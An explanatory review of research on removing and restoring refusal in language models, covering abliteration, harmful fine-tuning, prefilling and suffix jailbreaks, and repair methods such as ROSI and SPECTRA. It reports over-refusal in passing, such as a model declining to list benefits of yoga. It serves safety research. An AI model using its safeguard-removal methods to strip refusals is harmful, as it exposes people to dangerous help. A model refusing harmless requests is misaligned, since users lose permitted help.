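# What re-aligning a language model after safety removal shows about the depth of safety training

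## What re-alignment can measure, and what it must be compared with

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse requests for harmful help. Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can remove the refusals with a small edit or a little further training. Re-alignment is any training or edit that restores safe behaviour to a model that has lost it. Researchers re-align models partly to repair them and partly to find out what the removal did. If refusal returns after a handful of examples, the original safety training may have survived the removal, or refusal may just be easy to teach, in which case a model that had never learned it would learn it about as fast.

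### How a model acquires refusal and loses it

Pretraining first teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a vast body of general text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. Further training turns it into an instruct model, which answers questions, carries out tasks and usually declines harmful requests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes the common sequence. Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, in this case example answers to imitate. Preference tuning comes next and uses pairs of answers in which one is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used method for this stage. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model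 itself produces, comes last.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured safety along this sequence in the Olmo 3 models with 7 billion weights. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard test set. The figure was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% for the finished instruct model, so nearly all of the reduction came from imitating example answers. Even with no training in refusal, the base model gave no unsafe answer to about three in five requests, presumably through some mixture of declining, going off topic and not knowing the answer. Further training can also raise the rate above the base model's, since a version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the requests.

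*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports higher starting rates of harmful answers for other base models. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests and the Gemma-7B base model to 85.4%, compared with 0% and 2.1% for the instruct versions. Latif and colleagues used different test sets and judges, so the numbers cannot be used to rank the models.

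Refusal is a narrow behaviour in which the model declines a request, usually in stock words. The instruct version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues tried. Safe behaviour is broader, since a model can also respond harmlessly without declining.

A stripped model is an instruct model whose refusal behavior has been removed, either by fine-tuning it on harmful questions with compliant answers or by abliteration, which deletes the refusal direction. This is a direction in the model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ, and it influences whether the model refuses. Neither method turns the model back into a base model, since it still follows instructions and holds a conversation. It may also still detect that a request is harmful.

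### Counting refusals and counting harm

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and a program can estimate it by searching answers for stock refusal phrases. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. Another language model now usually judges which answers are harmful. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success can overstate the rate, because some of those answers are harmless.

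*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to count every response without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. The paper tested eight jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusal, on three models. Requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic scored 96.0% when success meant the absence of a refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a judge looked for a specific and convincing answer. On one model, 31 of 50 responses only translated the request back into English.

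The judge's criteria in that test came from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their StrongREJECT score runs from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and these ratings are then rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. A refusal or a rambling answer with no usable content scores 0. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses, phrase-matching overstated harm by 0.484 on average, and the StrongREJECT score overstated it by 0.012.

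This distinction matters as much for stripped models as for jailbroken ones. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), abliteration reduced refusals of harmless prompts to zero, but attack success on the harmful requests in the HarmBench test set rose only from 14.5% to 55.5%. The remaining 44.5% may include refusals, since the zero applies to harmless prompts, as well as answers that comply but are useless.

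A low harm score can also overstate a model's safety. Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks best at defeating refusal also tend to degrade the answers. Clumsy re-training could damage a model in the same way, making it appear safe because it is incompetent. A re-trained model might also score low because it refuses nearly everything. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of ordinary and safety examples raised the Llama-3.1-8B base model's refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful from 6.0% to 59.6%. A claim of restored safety therefore also needs tests of ability and over-refusal.

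Comparisons between models can also go wrong in two ways. First, judges make mistakes, and as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, a judge whose error rates differ between two systems will bias the comparison. In a hypothetical example, two models each give harmful answers 10% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of those. If it wrongly flags 10% of one model's harmless answers and 2% of the other's, it reports harmful-answer rates of 18% and about 11%, even though the models are equally safe. This could happen with a re-aligned model, which may well word its answers differently from the original. Second, the result depends on how many times each request is made. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues put 50 plain requests to Llama 2 and got no harmful answer. When they asked each one 100 times, half of the requests yielded at least one answer that their StrongREJECT judge counted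 as harmful.

### Four meanings of depth

"Shallow" and "deep" have at least four meanings in writing about safety training, and a result about one is easy to misread as a result about another.

Token depth is how far into an answer the effect of safety training extends. In this sense, which Qi and colleagues use in their title, safety training is shallow if it changes the base model's output mainly over the first few tokens. Prefilling tests token depth by fixing the first words of a model's answer and letting the model continue. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures token depth position by position, comparing training in stages with standard DPO. Staged training suppressed the words of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as DPO did, and the average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

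Spread is how widely refusal extends over a model's layers, components and internal directions. The main tool for measuring it is activation patching, which copies internal activations from one model or run into another to test what they cause. Using this method, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found that a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) had the dominant effect on refusal in their fine-tuned Llama model, and that the head worked against refusing. When they trained the same base model with ORPO, a preference-training method, the effect was spread out. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that finding refusal concentrated in a few components does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter.

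One measure of depth is how much editing or training it takes to remove a model's safe behaviour. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six weight updates. Another measure is how much it takes to bring safe behaviour back, and re-alignment experiments measure this most directly.

These properties can vary independently. In Gemma-2-9B, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found refusal spread about evenly over the components they tested, both after supervised fine-tuning and after ORPO. Yet the same set of attacks succeeded 31.0% of the time against the supervised model and never against the ORPO model. Wide spread alone therefore does not make a model resistant, at least to hostile prompts. Token depth and spread can also differ in principle. A model might be able to break off and refuse at any point in an answer but rely on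 one internal direction to do so, and deleting that direction would then remove all of its token depth. Similarly, safety training that is easy to remove may be either easy or hard to restore. An edit that blocks the path from recognising harm to refusing may need only a small repair, while training that overwrites the recognition itself may need a long one.

### Relearning savings

The idea of measuring a lost ability by the cost of its return is older than computers. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and timed how long it took to learn them again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, give his definition as

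savings = (L − Lₜ) / L

where L is the time needed to learn the material at first and Lₜ the time needed to relearn it after a delay t. If relearning takes half as long, savings are 0.5. In one of his experiments, new lists took 1,270 seconds to learn, while lists he had repeated 64 times the day before took 454, a saving of about 64%. The attraction of the method is that it can pick up memories which a test of recall misses.

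Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found a related effect in a small neural network. They trained it on 100 random pairings of inputs and outputs, then on five new pairings, which made it worse at the old ones. Next they retrained it on part of the original hundred. Early in this retraining, the pairings they left out improved nearly as much as the ones they rehearsed, even when they rehearsed only ten. They attributed this to each pairing being stored across many connections, so that correcting a few pairings pushes all the weights back towards their former values. They calculated that in the simplest kind of network, rehearsing 50 pairings should at first improve an omitted pairing about 94% as much as a rehearsed one.

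That is transfer to unrehearsed items, which is a different quantity from savings, and it must be applied to refusal with care. The improvement had to come from traces of the old learning because random pairings have nothing in common. Harmful requests do have a lot in common, so if a stripped model is retrained on examples about fraud and starts refusing questions about weapons again, its old weights may be returning, or it may have generalised from fraud, as a model with no safety history might.

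For re-alignment the savings formula becomes

savings = (cost for a never-aligned model − cost for the stripped model) / cost for the never-aligned model

with cost in training examples or steps, up to some fixed standard of safe behaviour. An example with invented numbers shows how much hangs on the reference. A stripped model reaches the standard after 10 safety examples. If the base model needs 400, savings are (400 − 10) / 400, or 97.5%, and it is hard to avoid the conclusion that something useful survived the stripping. If the base model needs 12, savings are (12 − 10) / 12, about 17%. The stripped model recovered just as fast in both cases, but in the second its speed says very little about the earlier safety training. Savings can even be negative, if the stripping left a model harder to align than one that had never learned to refuse.

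Murre and Chessa prove that savings do not depend on the performance threshold chosen, provided that learning grows in proportion to time. Fine-tuning does not progress that steadily. In the safety removal that Qi and colleagues recorded, attack success was 22.4% after two updates and 76.4% after four, so a slightly different threshold could greatly change the ratio between two amounts of training. Reporting savings at several thresholds would be safer.

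### The same safety data for three starting models

The ideal experiment gives identical safety data, with identical training settings, to the base, stripped and intact instruct models from one family. Training the base model shows how much training it takes to learn refusal for the first time, and training the stripped model shows how much it takes to relearn it. The intact model already refuses, so there is no meaningful relearning to measure. Giving it extra safety training, called layered safety, shows whether safety restored after a removal ends up different from safety added on top.

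Each of the three models then goes through two sets of tests. The first set examines mechanism by checking whether the original refusal direction again controls refusal, and whether activations copied from the original instruct model have their old effect. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, can show whether the model represents harm, but not whether it uses that representation. The second set applies the same removal method to all three models and records how much is needed to stop them refusing. The models should start with similar refusal rates, because one that already refuses less often will seem easier to strip of its safety training.

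Large savings together with a return of the old refusal mechanism would suggest that the safety removal had disabled refusal without erasing it. Large savings with a new mechanism would mean that something else had survived, perhaps the ability to recognize harm, which any refusal mechanism can use. Savings near zero are ambiguous, because the removal may have been thorough or the base model may have had so little to learn that there was nothing to save. How much a base model has to learn can vary by family. On one set of attacks, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem measured success rates of 72.1% for the Gemma-2-9B base model and 33.3% for Qwen3-8B, so a reference measurement from one family should not be used for another.

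The base model is also an imperfect reference because it has not learned to follow instructions, and some of the training it needs may go toward that rather than safety. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) shows that a small set of safety examples greatly improved open models that followed instructions but had clear safety weaknesses, so such a model can first learn to refuse from few examples. A fourth starting model, with the same instruction training but no safety examples, would isolate the effect of safety training.

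Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, used a control of this kind on speech recognition. They trained models on one language, switched them to another until they no longer output the first, and then retrained them on the first. The models relearned it in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had learned and lost a different language. The general benefit of training on an earlier language therefore explained little of the reduction.

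Ordinary variation between training runs limits all these comparisons. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) had planned to treat two language models as equivalent if their outputs differed by less than 0.03 on a standard distance, but models with the same training history and different random seeds were 0.040 apart. It would help to know how much two runs of the same re-alignment differ before calling a restored refusal mechanism new.

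## Deleting the refusal direction and writing it back

Researchers can write down exactly how abliteration changes a model, which nobody can do for fine-tuning, so abliteration is the simplest case for studying what a repair restores. The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. They examined 13 open instruct models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Some of the models learned safety through preference tuning and others through fine-tuning on example answers.

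### One direction in 13 models

In every model, the researchers found a single direction that was necessary and sufficient for refusal in the following sense. When they deleted it from the activations, the models almost stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the intact models had refused. They then added the direction to the activations while the models read 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

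The rate of harmful answers varied more than the drop in refusals might suggest. With the direction deleted, Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 78.0% of the HarmBench requests, up from 8.5%. Llama-2 70B did so for 62.9% of requests without its default system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation, but for only 4.4% with that prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. The two smaller Llama-2 models showed the same pattern, but the Qwen models did not. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the prompt explains all of the difference. Whatever the explanation, a Llama-2 model without its refusal direction could still behave safely when given written guidelines, so the deletion had not removed everything that the model could use to behave safely.

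### The geometry of deletion and addition

A language model holds a long list of numbers for each token it reads, and each component of each layer adds its output to that list. A direction is a fixed pattern across the list. A list of two numbers is enough to show what deleting a direction does.

Let the refusal direction be r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let a harmful request produce the activation x = (8, 4). The amount of r in x is 8 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8, or 8. Deletion subtracts that amount of r:

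x′ = x − (r · x) r = (8, 4) − (4.8, 6.4) = (3.2, −2.4)

The result has no component along r, since 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 is 0. This operation, called projection, moves the point x straight onto the line at right angles to r.

Suppose a harmless request produces the activation (5, 0). It has a component of 3 along r, so deletion subtracts 3r, or (1.8, 2.4), and leaves (3.2, −2.4), the same result as for the harmful request. The two activations differed only in their component along r, so after deletion the later layers receive the same activation for both requests. Adding 5r, or (3, 4), to the original harmless activation gives (8, 4), which is what the later layers would have received for the harmful request without deletion.

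Real activations have thousands of numbers, and two requests normally still differ in many other ways after the projection. Abliteration makes the deletion permanent by changing the weights so that no component can write along r. Arditi and colleagues show that this has the same effect as deleting r from the activations each time the model runs.

### Knowledge and the recognition of harm

Models keep most of what they know after abliteration. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores of the largest models in each of the five families changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the changes ranged from −0.7 to +1.5 points. Of the 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B scored outside the 99% confidence interval on any test of this kind.

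It is harder to establish whether an abliterated model still recognises harm, and the answer depends on what the deleted direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect and warned that it might instead represent "harm" or "danger". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal by reading activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer begins. Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model would refuse.

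In a further test of cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The model switched to "Certainly" when they pushed a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, but generally kept to "No" when they pushed it along the refusal direction. Without the added question, either push made the models refuse harmless requests. The refusal direction therefore seems to represent the decision to refuse more than the judgement that a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found the internal harm signal largely unchanged, so at least one method of safety removal leaves a model's ability to recognise harm largely intact.

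The evidence for abliteration is less direct. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. By the projection formula, deleting a refusal direction at that angle would leave the harm direction with about 99% of its length. However, the angle depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions are furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that they separate in some layers in all five model families it examined. Deletion would remove more of the harm signal in layers where the directions are closer together.

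Deleting one direction can weaken another even when the two are at right angles. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) constructed a refusal direction exactly at right angles to the usual one. Deleting either direction still weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix directions together. The harm signal most likely survives abliteration, but confirming this requires reading the signal from an abliterated model, as Zhao and colleagues did from fine-tuned ones.

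### How surgical the edit is

Arditi and colleagues described their edit as surgical, and the knowledge test results mostly support that description. However, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five of the largest models. This benchmark consists of questions that many people would answer with a common misconception. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions are close to those that models refuse, since they involve subjects such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies.

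Wollschläger and colleagues repeated the test on seven models, six of them newer, and found mostly larger drops, from 3.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B to 8.3 in Gemma-2-9B. When they instead deleted a direction they had optimised to control refusal while changing harmless answers as little as possible, the drops shrank to between 1.8 and 4.4 points. Some of the damage therefore occurred because the first direction affected more than refusal. The remaining drop may mean that refusing and resisting a popular falsehood depend on some of the same mechanisms, or that the optimised direction also affected more than refusal.

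Benchmarks that score correct answers can also miss changes in a model's inclinations. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), Fafuła looked for such changes by asking two instruct models and their abliterated versions to predict whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in the coming week. Over 18 weeks, with five answers per question from each model, this produced 21,600 decisions. The intact models never refused the task, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of abliteration.

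The abliterated Gemma model predicted a market rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original on the same evidence, and the abliterated Qwen model 7.4 points more often. This increase matched a hypothesis Fafuła had registered in advance. Both models also used fewer words of doubt when asked to argue against their own decision, although Fafuła chose the list of such words after the run. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. No version predicted the market with any skill, so the added optimism did not reflect better judgement.

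One independent researcher did this work, using edited models from a single community developer, and a more careful edit might do less. Such comparisons are also easy to get wrong. Fafuła discarded one full set of Gemma results after finding that a formatting file supplied with the abliterated model had garbled its instructions. Still, two model families shifted the same way on a task unrelated to safety. Restoring refusal may not reverse such a shift, so a re-aligned model could pass every refusal test and still differ from the original.

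### Refusal in several directions

Arditi and colleagues showed that deleting one particular direction is enough to disable refusal. Their paper's title suggests that refusal has only one direction, but their tests could not establish that, and deleting other directions might also disable refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found many directions that control refusal. They searched for cones, which are sets of directions made by mixing a few basic directions, at right angles to one another, in positive amounts. Every mixture had to work as well as the basic directions themselves. They found cones with up to five basic directions in all the models they tested, and within the Qwen2.5 family the larger models supported cones with more basic directions.

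The directions in a cone could still all act on one mechanism, because directions at right angles can affect each other. So Wollschläger and colleagues set a stricter condition, that deleting one direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several refusal directions met it. Each was weaker than the one before, but in Gemma-2-2B their effects added up, and deleting four of them together produced more harmful answers than deleting the usual single direction. Deleting several versions of the usual direction, taken from different layers, did not produce this increase.

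Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether the model ever uses the independent directions by searching for text that would suppress one of them when added to a harmful request. They found such text, and it produced harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as deleting the direction itself. Input text alone can therefore suppress at least that direction. However, they had optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which limits how distinct the mechanisms behind them can be.

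The result means that an abliterated model may still have other directions through which it could learn to refuse. Writing back the old direction does not use them, but retraining the abliterated model, or training a model while the usual direction is suppressed, might.

### Rank-One Safety Injection

If subtracting a direction removes refusal, adding that direction to the weights might restore refusal. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) call their version of this edit, which involves no training, Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI). "Rank-one" means that everything the edit adds to a component's output lies along a single direction.

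The size of the push is a chosen strength multiplied by the average of the numbers in the component's output. In the toy example, the deleted activation (3.2, −2.4) has an average of 0.4. With a strength of 5, the edit adds 2r, or (1.2, 1.6), giving (4.4, −0.8). This activation again contains some of the refusal direction, but it differs from the original (8, 4). The formula has no term for whether the request was harmful, so the edit relies on the rest of the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

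Abu Shairah and colleagues tried ROSI on four models from the Dolphin series, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. These models refused so rarely that there was little refusal to derive a direction from. So the researchers gave each model a system prompt telling it to reject harmful requests, derived the direction from its activations under that prompt, and removed the prompt before testing. They also tried a direction derived without the prompt. The table gives the share of responses to 550 harmful requests that a separate model judged safe.

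| Dolphin model | Before the edit | ROSI, direction derived with the prompt | ROSI, direction derived without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

The edit barely affected the models' usefulness. With the prompt-derived direction, they still answered at least 99.4% of ordinary requests, and their average score on a set of standard benchmarks changed by about 0.2 points.

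Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that uncensored models retain a latent safety direction. That is doubtful for three of the four models, which became less safe when the direction came from their own activations without the prompt (last column of the table). The prompt may have drawn out a general ability to follow instructions, in this case an instruction to refuse. A model with the same instruction training but no safety training might produce an equally good direction, but the experiment did not include such a model. The exception is the Llama model with 8 billion weights, which improved by 23.1 points without the prompt, so some of its own refusal signal had probably survived.

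The same paper also applies ROSI to intact instruct models, a form of layered safety, and one pair of models allows a comparison with restored safety. On plain requests, the edit raised the share of safe responses from 98.2% to 99.1% for the intact Llama-3.1-8B instruct model and from 65.8% to 100% for its Dolphin relative. DAN prompts, which tell a model to play a character without rules, succeeded against the intact model 0.3% of the time before the edit and never after it. Against the Dolphin model, they succeeded 90.3% of the time before and 82.3% after. This is a single suggestive case, since the two models differ in much more than their safety history, but it shows that a model with restored refusal can score perfectly on plain requests and still fail most of the time against a well-known kind of jailbreak.

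### Borrowing the direction from the original model

Fine-tuning on harmless specialist data can also unintentionally weaken refusal. The original instruct model is often still available, so a repair can take the refusal direction from it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), by Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, describes one such method, SPECTRA. They used versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B that other developers had fine-tuned on medicine, law or finance.

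Unlike ROSI, SPECTRA makes its push proportional to how much of the refusal direction a component already writes, counting only the part of the component's output that is most active on harmful requests. A harmless request should produce little of that direction and so receive a small push. As expected, SPECTRA raised the rate of false refusals on 1,000 ordinary instructions by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. When Chhabra and colleagues ran ROSI on the same models, it added 7.5 points, much more than ROSI's own developers found on the Dolphin models.

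The gains in safety varied. For the Gemma model fine-tuned on finance, attack success fell from 21.0% to zero on plain requests, and from 66.0% to 1.0% on requests with suffixes that a program had optimised to defeat refusal. For the Llama-2 finance model, attack success with the same kind of suffix fell only from 62.0% to 47.0%. The Gemma finance model also lost 5.0 points on one reading test, the largest loss on any general benchmark.

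In the medical version of Llama-2, Chhabra and colleagues found that the components at the layer they meant to repair wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than in the original model. Almost all of this loss came from a weaker signal arriving from earlier layers, rather than from changes to the layer's own weights. SPECTRA leaves those earlier layers unchanged and compensates later in the network. In a simplified version of the edit, using the original model's refusal direction cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 31% to 4%, while using the fine-tuned model's own direction cut it only to 25%.

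*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) takes one direction from an instruct model and applies it to many related models. Across eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B, the average safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, above the instruct model's 55.8. But three of the eight got worse when over-refusal and general ability were also counted. The results are rough, since all three language models that judged the answers agreed on only 22.4% of them.

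One of the eight was an abliterated model. Han and Takahashi's patch, like SPECTRA, multiplies what the model already writes along the direction, so it has no effect after an exact deletion, when that amount is zero. In the toy example, (3.2, −2.4) has no component along r to amplify. Such a patch could help an abliterated model only if the patch's direction differed somewhat from the deleted one. ROSI does not have this problem, because it bases its push on the average of the output. The abliterated model also needed little repair in this case, as its safety score was only 1.9 points below the instruct model's.

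### What a weight repair can show

On the evidence so far, refusal takes at least three steps. The model recognises that a request is harmful, some of its components write along the refusal direction, and later layers turn that signal into a refusal. Abliteration blocks the second step. If an edit that writes the direction back makes the model refuse again, the later layers must respond to the signal as they did before abliteration.

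A successful repair can also show that the model still recognises harmful requests, provided it still answers harmless ones. An edit that pushed every request towards refusal would make the model refuse everything, unless something else in the model still told the requests apart. The Dolphin model with 8 billion weights gave safe responses to every harmful request and answered every ordinary one, so it could still tell them apart. But it may have learned to recognise harm in pretraining or from general instruction training, and a repair cannot show which. These edits take little effort, but that does not count as relearning savings, because they involve no learning and nobody has compared them with the same edit on a model that had never learned to refuse.

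Writing the refusal direction back restores the old mechanism by construction. Finding that the repaired model uses this direction therefore doesn't show what the model would do if it had to relearn refusal through training.

The original attack should also work on the repaired model, because everything ROSI adds to a component's output is a multiple of r, and deletion removes all multiples of r. In the toy example, the repaired activation (4.4, −0.8) contains 2r. Subtracting that gives (3.2, −2.4), the activation before the repair. The same algebra holds for the full weights and for the other two methods, so deleting the direction that the repair wrote in gives the same model as deletion with no repair.

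In practice, an attacker would estimate the direction again from the repaired model and might get a slightly different one, so some of the repair might survive. None of the three papers reports an experiment measuring how much. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested their repaired models only against hostile prompts. Chhabra and colleagues also tested attacks that interfere with how a model chooses its next word, but they did not delete the direction a second time. Han and Takahashi exclude attackers who can edit the weights, though they warn that someone could weaken refusal by applying their patch with its sign reversed. At full strength, the reversed patch is the same operation as abliteration.

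## Safety concentrated in the first words of an answer

Deleting a direction shows where refusal is represented inside a model. Qi and colleagues also located refusal within the model's answers, by comparing what aligned models and their base models would write next at each point. In the models they examined, refusal was concentrated in the first few words.

### Divergence from the base model, token by token

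A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two models disagree about these probabilities:

KL = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p is the aligned model's probability for a token and q is the base model's. If the two models agree exactly, the divergence is 0. Suppose an answer can begin only with "I", as in "I cannot", or with "Sure". If the aligned model gives these 98% and 2%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.16. If, at a later choice between two tokens, the aligned model gives them 55% and 45% and the base model gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.005.

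Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 to write harmful answers to the 330 requests in their test set. They gave each request, followed by a growing portion of its harmful answer, to the aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. In both families, the aligned and base versions diverged far more over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer has begun, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

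Prefilling exploits this. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already filled in, and 57.0% of the time when the first 40 were. A made-up example shows how a model can look safe and still have this weakness. Suppose a base model starts to comply with half of harmful requests and finishes the harmful answer in 80% of those cases, so that 40% of its answers are harmful. If training cuts compliant starts to 0.1%, only 0.08% of its answers will be harmful. But the model will still finish 80% of the harmful answers that someone else starts for it.

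Ordinary safety training does little to change the second number. The example answers people write don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model itself produces, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, the model almost never produces the harmful continuations that training would penalize.

### A base model with a refusal opening

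Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse, making base models start their answers with a refusal. With "I apologize", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 14.4% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 14.1% for Gemma. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, close to those of the aligned versions. Base models have learned from pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

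The experimenters supplied the opening only for harmful requests, so the base models never had to distinguish which requests to refuse. Safety training has to add that ability, but the rest of the refusal then needs little further training. This complicates any argument from fast re-alignment, because a stripped model that regains its refusals after a few examples may have relearned little more than an opening. Even a fixed refusal prefix might restore much of its safe behaviour.

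### Training a model to turn back

If the problem is that models never practise refusing partway through an answer, one remedy is to train them to do it. Qi and colleagues built training examples from 256 harmful requests, half the time placing between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also included ordinary instructions with Llama 2's own answers, which kept the model from drifting on harmless tasks. Because Meta had not released Llama 2's safety training data, they applied this training to the finished chat model, which makes it a case of layered safety.

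The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended, and attacks that depend on an answer's first words became much less effective.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original model | After training to turn back |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffixes (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Trying many sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct requests) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

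The model became slightly less useful. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

The deepened model also stayed safer than the original after harmless fine-tuning. Training on a summarisation dataset raised attack success to 23.4% in the original and only 2.1% in the deepened model. The deepened model was still vulnerable to deliberate removal of its safety training. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, attack success was 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original.

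### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

The second remedy changes how the model is later fine-tuned, rather than the model itself. Qi and colleagues had found that when they fine-tuned an aligned model on harmful examples, the first few tokens had the largest errors and produced the largest weight updates. Harmless data had a similar effect. Ten updates on a database-query dataset raised attack success from 1.5% to 13.6%, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 14.9%. Their explanation is that the chat model assigns high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the new data lack, and that training the model away from these openings disturbs the refusal openings as well.

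Their modified loss multiplies the update for each token by a weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + (new probability / original probability)^β)

At the start of training the two probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1 and training works as in ordinary fine-tuning. If training makes a token ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model, a β of 2 cuts the weight to about 0.02, while a β of 0.1 leaves it at 0.89. Qi and colleagues set β high for the first five tokens and low for the rest, which keeps the opening nearly fixed while letting the rest of the answer change.

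With this loss, fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised attack success to only 4.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and to only 1.9% on Gemma instead of 81.6%. A weak constraint on every token gave no real protection, and attack success was 86.2%. A strong constraint on every token held it to 0.5% but left the model barely able to learn, and its accuracy after training on school mathematics was 2.1% instead of 41.7%. Protecting only the opening of the answer kept that accuracy at 37.4%. The method also needs ten initial steps at a reduced learning rate, without which attack success on Llama reached 29.1%.

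This is good evidence that fine-tuning removes refusal largely by changing how answers begin. The defence suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company controls the loss function. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune with the ordinary loss instead.

### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) generalise from observations like these to a claim about what safety training teaches. They start from the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, an older idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which style of answer to use. This is hard to test because a model that fails at a task may lack either the knowledge or the right format. It is easier to test for safety, since a model that can fulfil a malicious request must already have the knowledge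 to do so.

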